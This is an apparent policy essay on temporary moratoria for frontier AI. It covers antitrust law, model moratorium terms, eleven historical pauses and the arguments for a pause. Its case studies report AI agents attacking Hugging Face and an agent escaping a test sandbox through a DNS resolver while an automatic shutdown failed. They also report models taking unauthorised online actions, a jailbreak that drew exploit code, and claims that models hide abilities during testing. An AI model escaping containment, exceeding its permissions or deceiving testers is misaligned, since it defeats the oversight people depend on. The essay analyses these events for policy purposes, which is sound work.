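A promise by rival companies to delay their products looks very much like the kind of agreement between competitors that antitrust law exists to prevent. Good intentions are not a reliable defence in the United States. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to treat competition itself as a danger.

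EU law is somewhat more permissive. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop producing their least energy-efficient models, because the savings to consumers and benefits to the environment outweighed the loss of choice. AI companies would find this case harder to make, because they would have to show the benefits of avoiding a harm that may never occur.

Alaga and Schuett suggested that a third party, such as a common auditor, could reduce the antitrust risk by relaying warnings so that competitors do not have to talk to each other. This would help if the auditor reported only that a model had failed. But if each company had promised the auditor that it would pause if the others did, the arrangement might not help, because American courts can treat competitors who coordinate through an intermediary as having agreed with each other.

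The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. To win, they must show that there was an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are not enough by themselves. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive and may make company lawyers nervous about safety talks. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow such talks.

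A company that decides on its own to pause avoids the antitrust problem, but its competitors may carry on. A government order avoids the problem more completely, because the companies are obeying the law rather than a private agreement. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to prefer compulsory moratoria to voluntary ones, at least if several companies need to stop at the same time.

### Model terms for a failed assumption

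The terms below are a synthesis of the rules and proposals above. No government has adopted them.

1. The regulator may order a moratorium if two independent checks have refuted an assumption in its register, and the first report of an emergency assessment identifies a serious harm that could credibly follow.
2. The order stops only the activity that the assumption covered, including inside companies. Developers may continue that activity in sealed test environments.
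3. The order binds every developer that relies on the assumption and carries out the activity, regardless of how much compute it uses.
4. The moratorium lasts 60 days. The regulator may extend it once, by another 60, if it publishes what it has learned and what evidence is still missing. A longer stop requires a vote by the legislature.
5. The regulator must start building a replacement test immediately and report its progress every 30 days.
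6. A developer may resume when its system passes the replacement test, or when assessors find that its safeguards would contain the harm named in the order. The test must first have detected an agreed share of known dangerous cases.
7. If time runs out, the moratorium ends. The clock stops for any developer that withholds evidence or access.
8. Developers may challenge the order in court, but it stays in force until the court decides.

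In the example of large groups of agents, the first report would arrive on day 7 and the moratorium could begin the next day. If assessors kept to their schedule, they would publish a decision around day 49, 19 days before the order expired. That is a modest margin for a test nobody has built before, so a regulator would probably need the extension at least sometimes.

At the error rates used earlier, requiring two checks would make false alarms rare but miss about a fifth of real failures. The regulator could still use the emergency assessment to hold an individual system. Such a hold needs less evidence because it affects only one developer.

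Safety advocates would probably object most to the seventh term, because the activity could resume before anyone knew whether it was safe. Letting the moratorium continue by default would avoid this, but an understaffed regulator could then keep a whole industry waiting without ever having to justify the delay. Under the proposed terms, officials who are still worried after 120 days would have to persuade the legislature, using the evidence they had published during the moratorium. Legislators can be slow, so the regulator should send them a draft well before the deadline.

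## Pauses that have been tried, in AI and in other fields

No government appears to have imposed a temporary moratorium on frontier AI models, but officials have stopped individual AI products, and developers have stopped parts of their own work. In other fields, scientists and regulators have paused whole activities while they assessed the dangers.

This section covers eleven well-known cases, not a random sample. Six are pauses by or against leading AI developers, and five are occasions in other fields when people had to act before they could fully assess a danger. The section leaves out pauses that nobody noticed and proposals that nobody followed. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory agreed.

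### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Eleven days earlier, a bug in ChatGPT had exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for training models on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout Italy in response.

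The order had no end date, but in mid-April the Garante published a list of conditions and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet most of them. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, after four weeks. By then OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice and given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. It also asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. The Garante kept investigating, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI said it would appeal.

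The Garante was mostly applying old rules to a new product, which is not a paradigm shift. But one of those rules turned out to rest on a false assumption. European law gives people the right to have false information about them corrected, which assumes that whoever holds the information can find and change it. OpenAI said it could not yet do this with a language model, and the Garante accepted a procedure for deleting the information instead.

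The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected programmers there. The programmers' output on the software platform GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, so some of them had probably gone back to using ChatGPT.

### The American order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

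Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted security partners. On Friday afternoon the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

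A report from researchers at Amazon triggered the withdrawal. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic names, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little, but Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

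Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. It also argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything.

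IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes a different account from David Sacks, a White House adviser. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". Both accounts could be true if Anthropic knew what worried officials but never received a written explanation it could answer.

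During the pause, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to see why the models had to be withdrawn.

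The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It removed the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Mythos remained limited to approved American organisations.

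Officials never published a condition for ending the order. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials and the company had studied Fable together before its approval "to ensure alignment across the US Government". Another developer could hardly prepare for a test described so vaguely. The secrecy also invited suspicion about motives. Bove notes that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether that dispute influenced the order.

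The case did have two useful results. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and it began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. If the scale had existed in June, officials and Anthropic could at least have based their arguments on a shared measure of severity.

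This was not a paradigm shift, because developers routinely test for jailbreaks and Anthropic had said at the launch that it probably could not prevent all of them.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it also stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It did so because it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, at which its policy required a halt. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over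 safety.

When OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra tasks. It had added barriers so that no single security failure would give a model internet access. It had also extended its monitoring, which now began with detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token. Staff were expected to stop the work if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered.

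*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent escaped anyway on 20 September, while OpenAI was testing it on an information-search task without internet access. The agent found that it could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numerical ones computers use, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026) adds that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent ran for another two and a half hours. Under the August rule, someone should have stopped it about two hours earlier.

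The first pause did not prevent this because OpenAI strengthened the barriers it knew about but missed another way out. During those two weeks, its staff attacked the research environments to look for weaknesses, but they apparently overlooked the same one the designers had. The monitoring worked, but the shutdown failed, and a realistic drill might have revealed that failure. No one outside the company had to confirm that the repairs were adequate before training resumed.

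OpenAI gave its second pause a clearer exit condition. It would resume training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further for other weaknesses. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that this time OpenAI barred all internet access during frontier training.

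OpenAI itself judged that it had met the condition, and the public learned of the decision only three weeks later, on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had said they had found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. By then, OpenAI had also begun a wider search for weaknesses that might let a model escape.

The Hugging Face attack was a paradigm shift for any framework that judges single models shortly before release, because a group of agents did the damage during an internal test. Astra's hacking ability was not a paradigm shift, because OpenAI had planned for that danger in 2023. The September escape happened through an ordinary security fault, although finding it took an unusually resourceful program.

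### Anthropic's training pauses and its 14-day wait

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers three times, after an outside tester's misconfigured environment left the models connected to the internet. A few days later the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was meant to have internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards in all of these tests.

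Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the start of September, but some high-risk training was still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

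It also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks, Reuters reported. This was reasonable because the tests had caused the incidents, but a long pause would leave a developer knowing less about its most dangerous models. The incidents mostly showed that testers had handled a known risk badly, so the pause was not a response to a paradigm shift.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the two companies' pauses "a good first step". He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic had once promised to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing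 cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Theft and misaligned behaviour are familiar risks, so this pause was a precaution rather than a response to a paradigm shift.

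Outsiders cannot easily check what Anthropic's announced six-week pause in pre-training involves. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one group of models and would have used its chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that if a statement this public were false, someone would probably expose it. The METR staff working inside Anthropic may be able to determine what the pause involves.

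The six-week delay may also slow AI progress by less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a much longer pause and thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. But Anthropic's stated aim was to finish its security and alignment work before training began, and the delay gave it the full six weeks for that work.

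Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. This wait does respond to a paradigm shift, because AI that does AI research can be dangerous before anyone releases it.

Lifland expects this wait to have a larger effect than the six-week delay, because Anthropic would repeat it with every new frontier model. If the practice continued throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that could do nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that could do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. All these estimates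 are very uncertain.

Despite these two steps, Amodei still does not support a general halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

Biology underwent a paradigm shift in the early 1970s, when biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and join them to the DNA of another. Laboratory precautions had depended on which known organism a researcher was handling, so they offered little guidance on a bacterium that carried genes from an animal virus.

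In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. Most other research could continue. The group asked for the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, and proposed an international meeting early the next year.

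About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Nobody had the data to measure the danger, so they agreed on a scale that matched precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside. A few experiments stayed off limits. The agreement ended the pause after seven months. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scale into official guidelines, which it later relaxed as experience suggested that most of this research was safer than people had feared.

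As far as anyone knows, scientists respected the pause even though no law required it. They were a fairly small community, many of them depended on the same funders, and there was not yet much money to be made. AI companies in 2026 are under far more commercial pressure.

The American pause on gain-of-function research took much longer. Scientists doing this research alter viruses in ways that may make them more dangerous, often to learn how a pandemic might start. Experiments that helped bird flu spread between ferrets had been controversial since 2011. The dispute became urgent in the summer of 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax.

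That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten. It did not apply to privately funded research or to work in other countries.

The government named its assessors and said the pause would end once it had a new policy. A federal advisory board studied the question with help from the National Academies, and a consulting firm produced a risk analysis of more than a thousand pages. The pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department adopted a process for reviewing the riskiest projects before funding them. President Trump ordered another halt in May 2025. This case involved new evidence about a known risk rather than a paradigm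 shift, since a 2012 federal policy had already singled out experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021, American health agencies recommended that doctors stop giving Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare kind of blood clot, usually in the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. One had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, or roughly 1.1 million for each known case. The agencies acted quickly partly because doctors needed to know that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this kind worse.

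An expert committee met the next day, decided it needed more data, and met again on 23 April. By then, investigators had confirmed 15 cases among about 8 million doses. The rate was about seven per million doses for women aged 18 to 49 and much lower for everyone else. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume, and the agencies lifted the pause that day and added a warning. During the ten-day pause, the agencies found out who was most at risk and told doctors how to treat cases.

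This was a new risk, not a paradigm shift. The main trial had given the vaccine to only about 22,000 people, far too few to measure such a rare side effect, and regulators kept a reporting system for this reason. The Food and Drug Administration later revisited the decision to resume, sharply restricting the vaccine in May 2022 after more cases had appeared and when other vaccines were widely available.

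### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, though it never formally announced a moratorium. National governments blocked applications in committee, and in June 1999 five of them declared that they would oppose approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food supply. The "mad cow" crisis had made Europeans much less willing to trust official assurances about food. The EU had regulated modified organisms since 1990, and no new technique had made those rules obsolete, so the pause reflected a loss of confidence in the assessment framework rather than a paradigm shift.

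The EU used its pause on approving new genetically modified crops to write labelling and tracing rules and set up a food safety authority. The rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission approved imports of a modified sweetcorn.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay" in the EU's approval procedures. It did not decide whether modified crops were safe, or whether a country could require approval before their sale. The panel also rejected bans that six EU countries had placed on individual products the EU had already approved. Those countries defended the bans as provisional measures, but the EU's own scientists had found enough evidence to assess the products. The panel objected to officials using an unannounced delay in place of a decision,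 and an AI regulator could be tempted to do the same.

### Emergency controls on new drugs

Drug laws traditionally list banned substances by name. Before American officials add one permanently, they normally study its effects, its medical uses and how people abuse it. This worked while new drugs were rare, but chemists learned to alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result legally before officials had finished studying it. This was analogous to a paradigm shift in AI, because a change in how people produced drugs made the slow assessment of one substance at a time inadequate.

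Since 1984, American law has allowed temporary controls on an unassessed substance that poses an imminent hazard to public safety. The Drug Enforcement Administration must give 30 days' notice and consider how widely people abuse the substance and how much harm it does. The controls now last two years, and the agency can extend them by one year if it has begun the procedure for permanent control. In Britain, after consulting an expert council, ministers can impose temporary controls for up to one year, during which possession for personal use is not a crime.

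The British system worked as intended with methoxetamine, a drug similar to ketamine. Ministers restricted it temporarily in April 2012. The council assessed it that year, and permanent controls took effect in February 2013, before the one-year restriction expired.

The American system had more trouble with relatives of fentanyl, an extremely strong opioid. In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily controlled the whole chemical family, including versions that nobody had yet made. The controls were due to expire after two years, but Congress kept extending them until it made them permanent in July 2025. A pause like this can obstruct the research needed to end it. Researchers complained that the strict rules made it harder to study these substances, some of which might have helped treat overdoses.

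### Comparing the cases

The table shows whether each pause involved a paradigm shift and which of three features it had that might help a pause end well: a set decision date, an assessor other than the people who wanted to resume, and a published exit condition. Several entries are debatable. The drug row covers only the American controls on relatives of fentanyl.

| Pause | Paradigm shift? | Length | Date set? | Separate assessor? | Exit condition? | Public decision with reasons? |
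|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | No | 4 weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | 19 days | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, summer | Partly | 2 weeks | Unclear | No | No | Partly |
| OpenAI, September | No | 11 days | No | No | Yes | Three weeks late |
| Anthropic, summer | No | Several weeks | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Anthropic, pre-training | No | At least 6 weeks | Earliest date only | No | No | Not yet over |
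| Recombinant DNA | Yes | 7 months | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Gain-of-function research | No | 38 months | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | No | 10 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modified crops | No | 5½ years | No | No | Informally | No |
| Relatives of fentanyl | Yes | 7½ years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Congress |

The 14-day wait is not in the table because it is a standing rule. It has no separate assessor, and its only condition is that 14 days pass.

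Pauses with all three features ended with a public decision, though not always soon. Italy's pause lasted four weeks and the vaccine pause ten days, but the controls on fentanyl-related substances lasted more than seven years. The recombinant DNA pause nearly had all three features, but the scientists at Asilomar were largely judging their own field. The gain-of-function pause had assessors and an exit condition but no date, and it lasted more than three years.

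Giving a pause a fixed term seems to help less than fixing a date to decide what happens next. Congress repeatedly postponed the deadline for fentanyl-related substances. By contrast, the vaccine committee and the scientists at Asilomar had to meet on a particular day and say what should happen next. The terms suggested earlier for an AI moratorium include both a fixed term and a decision date.

None of these features is necessary for a short pause. The order against Fable and Mythos had no end date or published condition for lifting it, but it ended within three weeks, probably because the government and a company worth about a trillion dollars both wanted it settled. However, its ending gave other developers almost no guidance on how to avoid a similar order.

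The difficulty of the problem may explain much of this pattern. Vaccine officials had to count cases of a recognisable illness and sort them by age and sex, which they could do in ten days. The gain-of-function assessors had to weigh the benefits of research against the chance of a pandemic that had never happened, and a scheduled committee meeting would not have made that easy. Deciding whether groups of AI agents are safe looks more like the gain-of-function problem, although a narrower question, such as whether a particular safeguard contains them, could be closer to the vaccine one.

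Only three of the eleven pauses responded even partly to a paradigm shift, and they ended differently. At Asilomar, scientists who could not measure the danger replaced the old precautions with a new scale of precautions. American drug officials stopped listing chemical variants of fentanyl one by one and defined the whole class. The changes OpenAI announced in August 2026 mostly concerned containment, monitoring and training, and it described no new way to test how large groups of agents behave. These changes may have made another attack like the one on Hugging Face less likely, but when training resumed, nothing had replaced the assumption that the attack had refuted.

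## The argument for a temporary moratorium, premise by premise

Past pauses show that people can stop a risky activity for a while and later resume it. Whether they should do so after a paradigm shift in AI depends on an argument with five premises:

1. After a paradigm shift, existing assessments reveal little about the danger.
2. The possible harm is grave and hard to reverse.
3. Time will yield knowledge or safeguards that nobody has yet.
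4. The pause will hold, and will not merely move the activity elsewhere.
5. The costs are bounded, because the pause ends.

Anyone who accepts all five premises has good reason to support a temporary moratorium. But most of the premises are matters of degree, so it helps to work out how true each one has to be for the argument to work.

### Proposals to stop or slow AI

The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause of at least six months. Its signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and other AI research could continue.

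In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something milder, which he calls pacing the frontier. Amodei writes that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators embedded in each company would confirm this. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Those governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind, supported the proposal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

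David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, welcomed the call to slow down but thought it far too weak. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *‘State of emergency’*, quotes him as wanting "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". Two weeks later, civil society groups issued a joint statement with a similar demand. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the number of supporters, and Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories want governments to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier AI until five conditions are met:

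- Independent assessors certify models before release, including their containment and shutdown mechanisms.
- Companies disclose their safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies must prevent harm to human rights and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for executives.
- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as runaway self-improvement.
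- Governments strictly control AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The most detailed plan for a halt is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They expect the halt might have to last decades.

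Of these proposals, only the 2023 letter asked for a pause of a stated length, so fewer people are committed to the argument for a *temporary* moratorium than have called for a moratorium of some kind.

### Premise 1: existing assessments reveal little about the danger

Krueger holds this premise in its broadest form. He told Vennavally-Rao that the tests "basically don't work" and will become less reliable as AI gets smarter, because a model can behave well or hide its abilities during testing. A paradigm shift gives a narrower reason for doubt, since it undermines the tests that relied on the failed assumption but may leave others intact. For example, a test of whether one agent can find a software flaw is still valid for that purpose, even if it can't show what a thousand agents could do together.

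A critic can reply that an uninformative test is not evidence of danger. President Trump said in September that "negative forces" were raising concerns about "things that won't happen" (Hürriyet Daily News). Sinha (2026) makes the more careful point in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety fears have taken over public discussion of AI at least once a year since the 2023 letter. If each wave of alarm justified a pause, the industry would be paused most of the time.

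The critic is right about the logic. If we learn that a test cannot detect a danger, our estimate of that danger should return to what it was before the test, which might be very low. The premise therefore supports a pause only if there is an independent reason to suspect danger. For large groups of agents, the attack on Hugging Face provides one. If a company stored its models' weights in a new format that a test could not read, the failure would be inconvenient but would not justify halting the industry.

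Krueger's broad version also creates a problem for anyone who wants the moratorium to end. If a capable model can fool any test, it can fool the test meant to end the moratorium. Krueger can accept this because he wants an indefinite halt. Supporters of a temporary one have to claim that testers can build a replacement test that does not depend on the failed assumption, or that safeguards would work even on a model that was trying to deceive its testers.

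### Premise 2: the possible harm is grave and hard to reverse

Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He worries about a more capable group of agents behaving just as badly. In September, he thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

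Krueger explains why such harm might be hard to undo. People could still unplug a rogue AI system today, he told Vennavally-Rao, but one that had copied itself across many computers would be harder to stop, since "we wouldn't even know which computers to shut down". He thinks that without a change of course, rogue AI will more likely than not permanently disempower humanity within five years. Most researchers have been less pessimistic. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task.

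David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, suggested in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that such fears were overblown and said, "I think this is becoming a panic." Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who take AI seriously as a transformative technology, object more fully in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. Two of them made this case earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. In their first experiment, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers written by leading AI agents, but AI research agents have improved quickly since the summer, so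 this result may not hold for long.

Slow institutions do more to delay AI's benefits than to prevent its harms. A hospital may need years to approve and adopt a new diagnostic system, but an AI agent that breaks into the hospital's computers does not need the hospital's cooperation. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this, because they want resilience to become central to managing AI risk. If hospitals kept offline backups and repaired software flaws quickly, the same attack would do less damage and be easier to recover from. Greater resilience would therefore weaken the premise and reduce the need for a pause.

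Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience will be enough. Some technologies favour attackers, and biological weapons may be one of them. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could have the advantage until defenders had secured every important system. A pause would give defenders time to do that work, so it is compatible with a programme of resilience.

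Sacks would rather let product liability discourage dangerous releases, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Product liability requires a company that sells a harmful product to compensate the victims. From 9 December 2026, European rules apply strict liability to software, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Liability is a good incentive when the company can afford to pay. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because compensation cannot reverse deaths and a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more from $10 trillion of damage than from $1 trillion.

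### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have studied how irreversible harm should affect a decision when more information is on the way. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the classic analysis in 1974, and Claude Henry reached a similar result that year. Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley for a dam. If it waits, it can still build the dam later, but once it floods the valley, it cannot restore the landscape. Waiting therefore has extra value, because the government can use what it learns in the meantime. A planner who compares only the average costs and benefits of building today will miss this value and build too often.

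The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose that a system yields benefits of 10 in each of two periods, and has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, deploying it at any time causes a loss of 150. The expected value of deploying it now is

20 − 0.1 × 150 = 5

The developer could instead wait one period for a perfect assessment, then deploy the system only if it is safe. There is a 90% chance that it will be, and one period of benefits remains, so waiting is worth

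0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting is better, although it gives up half the benefits of a system that is probably safe. The advantage comes entirely from the assessment. If the developer waited and learned nothing, deploying in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the best choice would be never to deploy, which is worth 0. Arrow and Fisher called the gain from being able to learn before committing "quasi-option value", which here is 9 − 0 = 9.

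This depends on the harm being irreversible. Suppose instead that a dangerous system does damage of 75 in each period, and that the developer would notice the damage and switch it off after the first. Deploying now would then be worth

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 75) = 11.5

That is more than 9, so the developer should deploy the system and watch it carefully. Much of the disagreement over AI pauses is about which of these two cases is closer to reality.

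The starting probability matters just as much. If the chance of danger is 5%, deploying now is worth 12.5 and waiting for a perfect assessment is worth 9.5. With these benefits and losses, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above about 7%. Above about 13%, deploying now has a negative value, so even never using the system would be better. Sacks and Krueger could both be reasoning correctly from very different beliefs about how dangerous AI is.

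No real assessment is perfect. Suppose that it catches a share *s* of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one. The safe systems still contribute 9. A dangerous system that gets through brings one period of benefits and a loss of 150, a net result of −140, and this happens with probability 0.1 × (1 − *s*). Waiting is therefore worth

9 − 14 × (1 − *s*) = −5 + 14*s*

This exceeds 5 only if *s* is greater than 10/14, or about 71%. If the assessment caught half of the dangerous systems, waiting would be worth only 2, and the developer would do better to deploy the system at once than to wait and rely on the result.

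### Premise 3: time will yield knowledge or safeguards

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter came too early because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

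This is a good argument about laboratory research, but the 2023 signatories also wanted time to write rules, which did not require more capable models. The European Union took a year after ChatGPT's release to agree on rules for general-purpose models, and governments were still proposing basic emergency powers in late 2026. Officials had enough work to fill a six-month pause in 2023, though it is impossible to know whether the pause would have led to earlier rules.

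Amodei's argument can also count against a pause. If researchers learn by studying advanced models, stopping work on those models might stop the learning too. This would be a serious problem for the civil society proposal, which calls on companies to stop all frontier AI development immediately. It is less of a problem for a moratorium that allows the activity to continue in sealed test environments, where researchers could still examine the systems that cause concern.

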